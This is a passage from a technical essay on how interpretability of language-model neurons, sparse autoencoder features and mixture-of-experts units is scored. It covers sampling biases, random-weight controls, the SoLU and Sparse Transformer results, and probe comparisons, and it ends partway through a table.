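Scoring on random text alone would avoid the bias towards strong activations, but 1,000 tokens contain only one activation of the rare neuron on average. If its activations occur independently, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none, which leaves the correlation undefined, and a 37% chance of containing exactly one.

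When a sample contains only one activation, one or two predictions determine the score. A simulator that predicts activity only on the active token scores 1. Also predicting activity on one other token lowers the score to 0.71, and missing the active token lowers it to about zero. Collecting 50 activations would take about 50,000 tokens for a neuron active on one token in 1,000, and about 1.7 million for a memory slot active on three tokens in 100,000.

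*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* points out that the choice of text collection determines which features researchers can score, and describes the resulting selection bias as small. The bias could be larger for memory slots. A slot for some topic in organic chemistry might never activate on a collection of news articles, and the average score would then cover only the slots that news activates.

Dense neurons have the opposite problem. A neuron in a SwiGLU layer is almost never exactly zero, so if "inactive" means zero, there are no inactive examples. The researcher has to choose a threshold, and this choice also sets the firing rate. If a neuron's activations followed a bell curve centered on zero, these would be the results:

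| Tokens that count as active | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| Above zero | 50% |
| More than one standard deviation above zero | 16% |
| More than two standard deviations above zero | 2.3% |
| More than three standard deviations above zero | 0.13% |

The same neuron could count as firing often or rarely, depending on the threshold. Any threshold also separates nearly identical activations, as a threshold of 2 standard deviations separates 1.99 from 2.01, and no explanation in words could tell those apart. Leaving out examples near the threshold would avoid this problem, but it would make the test easier and ignore part of the neuron's activity. Memory slots and experts have fewer borderline cases, because the layer doesn't use most of them on a given token.

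Long examples can make the problem worse. Quirke and colleagues use passages of 256 tokens. If activations were spread evenly, 77% of these passages would contain no activation of the rare neuron, but almost every passage would activate the frequent neuron at least once. The few passages that didn't activate the frequent neuron would probably be unusual in other ways, such as being long tables of numbers, so a scorer could recognize them without understanding the neuron.

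### Texts close to the concept

Random inactive examples are usually easy to reject. Suppose 2% of the rare neuron's inactive tokens are close to its concept, and the explanation matches half of these and none of the rest. The false-match rate is still 1%, and the balanced accuracy with random inactive examples still 0.945. If the inactive examples are all sampled from the tokens close to the concept, the explanation is right about only half of them, and the balanced accuracy falls to $(0.90+0.50)/2=0.70$.

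A score of 0.70 would be misleading on its own, since close cases are rare in ordinary text. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 examples that activate the feature, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 more on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar output direction is active. Two language models from different developers each write descriptions and test the other's, which makes it less likely that a description relies on wording that only the model that wrote it would understand.

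Hard examples also allow a much more precise estimate of the false-match rate if the researcher knows how common they are. In the example, 50 random inactive tokens give an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Fifty inactive tokens close to the concept give an estimate of 50% with a standard error of 7 points. Because only 2% of inactive tokens are close, the overall estimate is 2% of 50%, or 1%, with a standard error of 0.14 points. Random sampling would need about 5,000 tokens to be that precise. This method works only if nearly all false matches occur among the close tokens, which a researcher can check with a larger random sample for a few units.

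Hard examples are less suitable for comparing networks of different sizes. A larger autoencoder might have separate features for "stop" after "don't" and "stop" after "won't", so texts from neighboring features would be very similar to those that activate the feature being scored. In a smaller autoencoder, the nearest neighbor might be a feature for "end" or "finish". The test would therefore be harder for the larger autoencoder, which could score lower even if its explanations were just as good.

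### When top and random excerpts give different rankings

Top-and-random sampling can change which units score higher. In 2023, researchers trained an early sparse autoencoder on the running vector of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared its features with the vector's individual coordinates. The features did no better than the coordinates on the combined top-and-random score, but they did better on both the top excerpts and the random excerpts when each set was scored separately.

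This was possible because the score is a correlation over all tokens pooled together. Some coordinates were highly active throughout an entire excerpt, for example one consisting mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to predict which excerpts had high activations, but not which tokens within them did.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives a formula that separates the two parts:

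$$r=\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the real and predicted averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions.

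Suppose a coordinate has $B=\hat B=0.81$ and $r_{\text{between}}=0.8$, but $r_{\text{within}}=0$, so the explanation predicts none of the variation within an excerpt. Its score is $0.8\times0.81\approx0.65$. A feature that is active on isolated tokens might have $B=\hat B=0.09$, $r_{\text{between}}=0.9$ and $r_{\text{within}}=0.6$. Its score is slightly lower, $0.6\times0.91+0.9\times0.09\approx0.63$, even though its explanation predicts individual tokens much better. Top-and-random scoring therefore favors units that stay active for whole passages.

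The original data from OpenAI's 2023 project has the same weakness. In the published files for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's top excerpts come first. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested a rule that ignores the explanations and predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none on the rest. Over 400 neurons, this rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. The rule was chosen after the data had been examined, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

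### Networks with random weights

A high score might also reflect the structure of ordinary text more than anything a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the running vectors of five versions of each model:

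- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights of about the same size as the trained ones
- a model with the same kind of random weights but the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise every time the token appears

They then took 100 features from each autoencoder, used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test explanations of them, and measured the fuzzing results by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three versions with untrained or random weights overlapped across layers, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This is consistent with an earlier study of a one-layer model,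 in which automated scores distinguished trained from random weights.

The features themselves were less alike than their scores. Features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $w$ in its strongest examples. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one with its activation divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if their features became more abstract, but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained model had both a high entropy and a high score.

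Random weights can produce such features because they preserve much of the structure of their input. If a token's vector $x$ is a sum of a few active concepts, then $x=Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a sum of the same few concepts in new directions, which an autoencoder can still find. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. With noisy embeddings, a token has no fixed vector, so there is no such structure to preserve.

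Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't by itself show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect learned computation, and they recommend random baselines and measures of abstractness. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

A possible reply, which they partly anticipate, is that the scores are correct. A feature that is active only on "papers" is easy to understand, even if no training produced it. I find this persuasive if the score is meant to measure whether a unit has a short explanation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one network design learns more understandable units than another.

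Some features of the random networks lacked a good explanation. One was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", but its explanation began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The explainer gave a semantic description and missed the repeated letters.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026), kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction to add to the reconstruction. Some of the autoencoders had a fixed random encoder, and others had a fixed random decoder. In a third version, each decoder direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point.

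For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 features per autoencoder, each on 50 texts where the feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version whose directions could move only slightly. They conclude that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they describe this as a criticism of the tests and not a rejection of autoencoders.

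The 0.88 is less surprising than it looks, because activation-based scores depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and training could change the encoder in that version. The version with a random encoder is the more relevant control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The automated score therefore distinguishes trained activation patterns from random ones to some extent.

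The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is also close to the smallest difference such tests can reliably detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference between two single runs has to be at least 0.016 to be reliable. That threshold may be somewhat different for a test with different samples. When Chanin trained several similar autoencoders from three seeds each, the automated score couldn't reliably distinguish differences between designs from variation between seeds and between stages of training.

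### Controls a score should beat

Scoring a random network shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture. This network should have the same layers, type of unit and rule for selecting units as the trained one, but new random weights. In a mixture of experts, the router should also be untrained. The same token has similar vectors each time it appears, so even a random router would tend to send it to the same experts, and an expert could look specialized before any training.

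Comparing the chosen units with random directions in the trained network shows whether the units score better than arbitrary directions. For a random direction $v$ and a layer's activations $h_t$, the researcher sets a threshold $c$ so that $v\cdot h_t>c$ on the same share of tokens as activate the unit. Otherwise, a rare unit and a random direction would differ in firing rate, which alone can change a score. The 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M included random directions with a threshold similar to the autoencoder's, and the threshold didn't noticeably improve their top-and-random scores.

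The lookup table of tokens that Bills and colleagues used as a baseline shows whether an explanation captures anything beyond individual words. Write $m(w)$ for the table's prediction, the unit's average activation on token $w$. The covariance between the real activations $a$ and these predictions equals the variance of the predictions, so their correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{table}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}.$$

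Suppose "stop" makes up 0.1% of all tokens, and a feature that is either on or off is active on 40% of "stop" tokens and on nothing else. The table predicts 0.4 for every "stop" and scores about $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$. An explanation that mentions the preceding "don't" or "won't" could score higher, up to 1. If the feature were active on every "stop", the table would already score 1 and no explanation could beat it. Failing to beat the table can therefore mean that a unit is very simple rather than hard to understand. The table should come from different text than the test, because otherwise it would exactly predict the activation on any token that appears only once.

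A scorer can also guess the answers from the way the test was built, which none of these controls would reveal. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found this problem in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the paper reconstructed them from the code. When the marks in the inactive examples were placed randomly, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880.

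The language models showed no sign of relying on this clue in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer. Trained scorers are more likely to rely on it. The score of the paper's own small scorer fell by 63% when the strongest activation was no longer in the middle of the excerpts, and a version trained without explanations still reached 83% of the original score.

Swapping explanations between features directly tests how much a score depends on the explanation. On excerpts cut at random positions, one commercial scorer averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given swapped ones. An open simulator with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with the right explanations are much lower than many in the literature, but nearly all of each one depends on the explanation.

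Each network in a comparison needs its own controls. Suppose a sparse network's units score 0.85 on average and a dense network's score 0.65, while random versions of the two networks score 0.80 and 0.50 respectively on the same test. The sparse units are easier to explain, but training accounts for 0.05 of their score, compared with 0.15 for the dense units.

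## Neurons in sparse and dense networks compared

Sparse and dense networks can differ in size, accuracy and computation per token. Each of these can affect how interpretable their neurons look, so researchers have to decide which to hold equal before comparing scores.

### What to hold equal

Comparing a sparse and a dense network with the same loss, the error they make in predicting the next token, shows which design is easier to understand among models of the same quality. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that the comparison has to account for quality because a linear regression would be highly interpretable but would predict very badly. However, a sparse network usually needs many more neurons to reach the same loss. Each neuron can then have a narrower role, so some of the sparse network's advantage may come from its width.

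Matching the two networks on width, the number of neurons per layer, removes that advantage, but the dense network will then normally have the lower loss. If it has learned more, its neurons may represent harder concepts, and the sparse network may look more interpretable partly because it has learned less.

Researchers can also match sparse and dense models by their number of parameters, the trained weights. Matching total parameters gives both models equal memory but puts a mixture of experts at a disadvantage, because it uses only some of its weights on each token and so tends to predict less well than a dense model of the same total size. If researchers instead match active parameters, the weights used on each token, computation is roughly equal, but the sparse model has an advantage because it can store far more weights.

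A random sample of 100 neurons estimates the average interpretability score about as precisely in a network with 40,000 neurons as in one with 5,000. But comparing the 100 highest-scoring neurons from each would favor the larger network, because it has more chances of producing a high score. Reading an explanation of every neuron would take eight times as long in the larger network, although following a single token might take less time if only a few neurons are active.

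OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* plots interpretability against loss for many models rather than comparing one matched pair. These models are sparse in a different sense, in that most of their weights are zero. The measure of interpretability is the size of the smallest circuit that can still perform a simple task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds this circuit by removing nodes, which it does by fixing their activations at the average over the training text. At a fixed model size, more zeros made the circuits simpler but the model less capable, while models that were both larger and sparser could have simpler circuits and be more capable. The same kind of plot for neuron scores would show whether a sparse design's advantage holds at every loss or only at the one a researcher chose.

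### Dead units and the share of computation covered

It makes sense to leave dead neurons, which are never or almost never active, out of the average, since they do nothing that needs explaining. But if a quarter of a layer's 16,000 neurons are dead, the layer effectively has 12,000, and that is the number to use when matching widths. Including dead neurons can also change the average considerably. If the live neurons in this layer average 0.87 and the dead ones get 0.5, the score for guessing, the overall average is about 0.78.

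Neurons that are active too rarely to score still contribute to the output, so excluding them leaves part of the network unexamined.

Even when every neuron has a score, the average doesn't reveal how much of the network's work the well-explained neurons do. One way to estimate this is to weight each neuron by the average size of what it adds to the output. With $m_i$ for the activation and $v_i$ for the value vector, that weight is $c_i=\mathbb{E}\,|m_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, and the share covered by neurons with a score $S_i$ of at least $\tau$ is

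$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge\tau}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Suppose 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons score 0.95 and the other 100 score 0.55, so the average is 0.91. If each of the 100 contributes 30 times as much as each of the 900, then coverage, the well-explained neurons' share of the total contribution, is only $900/3{,}900$, or 23%. In a second network, 500 neurons score 0.95, 500 score 0.55, and all contribute equally. Its average is 0.75, but its coverage is 50%. Someone trying to follow the computation would probably prefer the second network.

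Weighting by firing rate, as in the previous section, is a cruder version of this measure because it counts weak and strong activations equally. But this measure also has weaknesses. Contributions can cancel out, and a long value vector has little effect if later layers are insensitive to its direction. The measure also treats a neuron as either fully explained or not explained at all. Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its effect, so a score based on those activations misses most of what the neuron does.

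### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

The researchers behind *Softmax Linear Units*, most of them at Anthropic, changed a language model's activation function to make its neurons easier to interpret. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax over the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large input, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A concept spread thinly over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, so training favors concentrating it in one neuron.

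On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales the layer's activations, removed this penalty. In models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the remaining difference was equivalent to changing the model's size by 5% or less. The two designs also had the same width and nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison held almost everything equal.

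Some of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They compared 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. A rater spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages with its activations highlighted, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU increased the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons from each model, a nine-point gap could easily be chance.

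Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize. The raters' standards also affected the size of the benefit. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

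LayerNorm complicates the result because it makes a uniformly weak pattern as strong as any other. It subtracts the layer's mean activation and divides by the standard deviation. For example, SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). The first output is more than five times as large, but LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). The raters saw the activations before LayerNorm, when the second pattern is still weak, but the rest of the model receives them after LayerNorm, when it is as strong as the first.

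Elhage and colleagues suspect that LayerNorm let SoLU models keep some concepts spread over many neurons by recovering activations that SoLU had suppressed. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal, not blind, and covered only one neuron. The performance results also support the suspicion, because SoLU models caught up with ordinary ones only when LayerNorm was added. SoLU may therefore have raised the share of readable neurons while moving other features into weak activations, where they are easier to miss.

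The extra LayerNorm also seems to account for some of the gain in ratings. A 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their metric because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, particularly if the design encourages large activations to have a single meaning. They now consider such ratings a poor guide for experiments that try to create monosemantic models.

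In 2023, Bills and colleagues also trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and reported that this improved explanation scores. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that the neurons represent clearer concepts. A function that removes weak activations also removes the behavior that a short explanation is least likely to predict, so scores could rise even if the strong activations were as mixed as before.

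### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer* tests sparsity more directly by keeping only the $K$ largest activations in each feed-forward layer during training and setting the rest to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained 35 small models, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings of $K$, including no limit. All the models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, with the same random seed and data order.

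For the main comparison, the researchers chose a sparse model with 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer. In this model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, compared with 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same limit on active neurons. They scored 100 random neurons from the sparse model and 100 from each of three dense models. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation based on the strongest activations, then used it to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The researchers sampled the activating texts in a way that favored strong activations.

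The table compares the sparse model with the two most relevant dense ones. The numbers of weights follow from the models' dimensions.

| | Sparse | Dense, same loss | Dense, same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Limit on active neurons | 8 | None | None |
| Feed-forward weights | 21 million | 2.6 million | 21 million |
| Feed-forward weights used per token | 10.5 million | Up to 2.6 million | Up to 21 million |
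| Detection score | 0.866 | 0.605 | 0.667 |
| 95% interval | 0.82–0.91 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.61–0.72 |

The sparse model scores much higher than the dense models under both matching rules. Its explanations score 0.366 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.105 above for the dense model with the same loss. Width alone seems to help only a little. The wider dense model scored 0.062 higher than the narrower one, with overlapping intervals, while limiting the active neurons at the same width added 0.199.

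The scores don't include a comparison between sparse and dense models with equal active parameters. The sparse model has to compute every neuron's match with the input before it can select the top eight, so it uses half of its feed-forward weights on each token. A dense model with 4,096 neurons per layer would use about as many weights. Such a model is among the 35, and its score is probably between 0.605 and 0.667, the scores of the models with the nearest widths on either side.

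Nor do the scores show how much sparsity is needed, because the models with limits of 16, 32 or 64 weren't scored. For loss, *Sparse Transformer* fits the relationship

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the layer's width divided by the 256 dimensions of the running vector. According to this formula, lowering the limit from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. That makes strict sparsity look affordable, provided the relationship holds for much larger models.

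### What the balanced test misses

The sparse neurons have an average firing rate of 8/8,192, or about 0.1%, the same as the rare neuron in the previous section. Because they fire so rarely and the test used only ten silent texts per neuron, the score of 0.866 is weak evidence of how well a person could predict them while reading a story.

The test also puts little weight on faint activations. The researchers examined 20 random sparse neurons, including their weaker activations, and considered all 20 interpretable. One of them is most active on the dash or colon after phrases such as "something strange", just before the story reveals what the thing is. At about a tenth of that strength, it is also active on "It" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw away a telephone. This neuron is active on 0.45% of tokens, while another, for the phrase "made sure", is active on 0.01%. Measuring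 specificity at several levels of activation would show how common stray activations like the one on "It" are and how much they contribute.

### Twelve neurons for one prediction

The researchers also looked for circuits, the smallest groups of neurons that could account for a prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. When the researchers set all feed-forward neurons except a group of 11 to zero, the model kept 96% of that probability. Setting only those 11 to zero reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. If each word of the prompt is one token, at most 400 neurons were active, so the circuit is a small part of the activity even in a sparse network.

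Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to keep at least 95% of the original probability, and only one prompt needed more than 50. But neurons that are enough to produce a prediction aren't always necessary for it. For a prompt about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons were enough, yet removing them left 90% of the probability. Other neurons evidently support the same answer, so explaining only those three would not fully explain the prediction.

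These circuits cover only feed-forward neurons and leave attention running as usual. *Sparse Transformer* also doesn't give circuit sizes for its dense models, so the results show that small circuits exist in the sparse model, but not that sparsity made them smaller.

To examine what happens to sparse neurons under compression, the researchers also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, involving the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The theory of superposition predicts this kind of mixing. However, because the dense layer was trained to copy a larger sparse one, combining that layer's features was almost unavoidable. A dense layer trained directly on text might learn different features.

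### How far children's stories go

Unlike existing models, the models in this small, controlled experiment differ only in width and sparsity, so a large gap in their scores is good evidence that sparsity can make neurons easier to explain. But the researchers used only one random seed per design, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

TinyStories is also unusually easy to divide into simple concepts. Its stories use a small vocabulary and repeat the same formulas. The 20 neurons include one for the lesson at the end of a story, one for loud noises and one for dizziness. With 8,192 neurons in each layer, the model may have room for nearly every pattern it needs. General web text contains far more concepts, many of them rare, and *Sparse Transformer* acknowledges that its models are too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. SoLU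 helped less at 64 layers, so the gap may not stay the same in larger models.

### Ordinary neurons scored like autoencoder features

Dense neurons look less bad when compared with sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use because they expect neurons to be uninterpretable. Ye and colleagues tested the feed-forward neurons of five existing language models with SAEBench, the benchmark for sparse autoencoders. They scored the neurons as they are and after keeping only the ten largest activations in the layer at each token. Correcting for the lengths of the value vectors made almost no difference in either case.

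The table shows their results for a middle layer in each of two models. "Output reproduced" is the share of the variance in the layer's output that each method captures.

| | Gemma 2 2B, detection score | Gemma 2 2B, output reproduced | Llama 3.1 8B, detection score | Llama 3.1 8B, output reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 70% | 0.817 | 59% |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 64% | Not tested | Not tested |
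| All neurons | 0.710 | 100% | 0.751 | 100% |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 16% | 0.807 | 24% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 100% | 0.656 | 100% |

The version with ten neurons scores within 0.01 of the autoencoder, but it reproduces only 16% to 24% of the output. Gemma's layer has 9,216 neurons, so keeping ten gives them an average firing rate of about 0.1%, nearly the same as in the Sparse Transformer. Unlike Gemma, the Sparse Transformer learned to work with so few neurons. Gemma's ten strongest neurons are fairly easy to explain, but the others produce most of the layer's output. All the neurons together reproduce the whole output, but they score 0.07 lower than the autoencoder.

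Ye and colleagues describe a detection test with 14 texts, exactly two of which activate the feature, instead of SAEBench's usual four activating texts. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.857 on such a test, higher than any method in the table. The detection scores therefore shouldn't be compared with those of the Sparse Transformer, whose test was balanced.

Other SAEBench measures gave mixed results:

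- Simple classifiers that used a few units to detect a concept did about as well with Gemma's neurons (0.827) as with autoencoder features (0.846). But neurons with random weights reached 0.798.
- Neurons did better on feature absorption, which occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Gemma's neurons scored 0.000 and its autoencoder 0.087, where lower is better.
- The autoencoder was better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, with 0.170 against 0.041. Ye and colleagues consider this measure unstable.
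- Editing a single fact about something, such as which continent Japan is in, succeeded about 1% of the time with neurons and 0.2% with the autoencoder.

A human check also found little difference between neurons and autoencoder features. One of the paper's authors read the top ten texts for 50 units of each type from Gemma, without knowing where they came from, and sorted the units into three groups.

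| | Surface pattern, such as a particular word | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The rater found a pattern in 28% of the neurons and 30% of the autoencoder features. Neurons may be "nearly as interpretable" as autoencoder features, but this rater found no pattern in about 70% of either. With 50 units of each type, the comparison could have missed a real gap of up to about 20 percentage points. The transcoder did clearly better, at 54%, although most of its lead came from surface patterns.

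The neurons and the transcoder features were mostly different, so overlap alone doesn't explain their similar scores. Only 5.7% of the neurons closely matched a transcoder feature, and 41% had nothing similar. The rater found a pattern in 23 of 50 matched neurons but in only 9 of 50 without a counterpart. A transcoder may therefore recover some of the neurons that are already easy to read, while its other features either usefully decompose the rest or are artifacts of the transcoder.

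The sparse neurons in *Sparse Transformer* are known exactly, so they provide a check on how faithfully transcoders and sparse autoencoders recover a model's units. The average similarity between a neuron's value vector and its closest match was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. A feature can thus get a good interpretability score without being one of the parts the model uses.

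Dense neurons also do better in studies of circuits than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be as small as those made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a test of subject–verb agreement. That is more than the median of 12 in the Sparse Transformer, but the models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show the effect of sparsity.

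It is therefore too strong to claim that dense neurons are unreadable. Some have clear meanings, Cammarata's audit suggests that many more may have them under a looser definition, and autoencoders improve on them less than one might expect. But Ye and colleagues' results don't show that dense neurons are as interpretable as those of a network trained to be sparse. They compared neurons with the units produced by tools for analyzing dense models, and their rater could recognize no pattern in most units of either kind.

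## Scoring experts

Researchers can score a mixture of experts at two levels, the individual neuron and the whole expert. A neuron inside an expert is much like a neuron in a dense layer, except that it does nothing unless the router selects its expert. When the whole expert is the unit, one explanation has to cover the combined work of all its neurons. A good score at one level doesn't guarantee a good score at the other. For example, an expert is polysemantic even if each of its neurons has one clear meaning, when those meanings include chess openings, Welsh place names and tax law.

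### Measuring an expert's activity

The simplest measure is whether the router selected the expert. But OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, uses 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for every token. The average expert therefore works on 12.5% of all tokens, and much of that work may hardly matter. The router weight $g_i(x)$ adds some detail, but it only scales the expert's output, which may be close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the length of the output vector:

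$$A_i(x)=g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2.$$

Suppose one expert has a router weight of 0.4 and an output of length 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 10. Their activations, weight times length, are 0.2 and 1, so the second expert changes the running vector five times as much despite its lower router weight. Adding up the activations of an expert's neurons wouldn't measure this change, because two strongly active neurons can have value vectors that cancel out.

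This measure does not account for the direction of the output. An expert that promotes closing brackets in one text and suppresses them in another can look equally active in both. An expert that added the same long vector to every token it processed would also look very active, even though its output would not vary with the text.

For neurons inside experts, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, use a similar product. The importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ over a set of texts $D$ is

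$$I_i^e(D)=\Big(\sum_{t\in D}\big[g_e(t)\,m_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert v_i^e\rVert_2,$$

where $m_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $v_i^e$ is its value vector. This ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the output, which is a different matter from how easy they are to understand.

### Probing neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones using k-sparse probes, which test whether a concept can be detected from at most $k$ neurons. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements such as superscripts, 20 code elements such as loops, and 10 simple text properties such as capital letters. Part-of-speech tags or pattern matching could identify all of these, so the results may not extend to more abstract concepts.

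For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. In a dense model, they used all of these tokens to train a probe on every layer. In a mixture of experts, they trained a probe on every expert, using only the tokens routed to it. For each concept and value of $k$, they then kept the best layer, which in a mixture of experts was the layer with the best single expert.

The comparison matched models by active parameters and, where possible, used models from the same family. Experts often reached nearly their best score with a single neuron ($k=1$), while dense layers needed more neurons to reach similar scores. The gap was largest at $k=1$ and appeared in all four groups of concepts. OLMoE-1B-7B, with about one billion active parameters, also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size.

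The advantage was larger for models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which has the least sparse routing of the six, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. This agrees with *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, in which Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in toy models with sparser routing. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend also holds in full-sized models and that sparse routing, rather than size, is the main cause.

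### Problems with the probe comparison

Because each expert's probe uses only the tokens that reached that expert, its positive and negative examples may no longer be equal in number. If a share $p$ of the tokens are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$\text{F1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 on a dense layer, where half of the tokens are positive. If 95% of an expert's tokens are positive, the score is 0.97, even if none of the expert's neurons detects the concept. The score would also be about the same for one neuron as for 64, which Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of monosemantic neurons. Such an expert would be good evidence that the router sorts tokens by concept, but not that the expert's neurons detect the concept.

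Taking the best expert also gives some models far more tries than others. A quarter of the 5,000 tokens are for testing. The table shows, for some of the models, how many probes there are for each concept and how many test tokens each probe would have if the router spread the tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | None | 32 | 1,250 |
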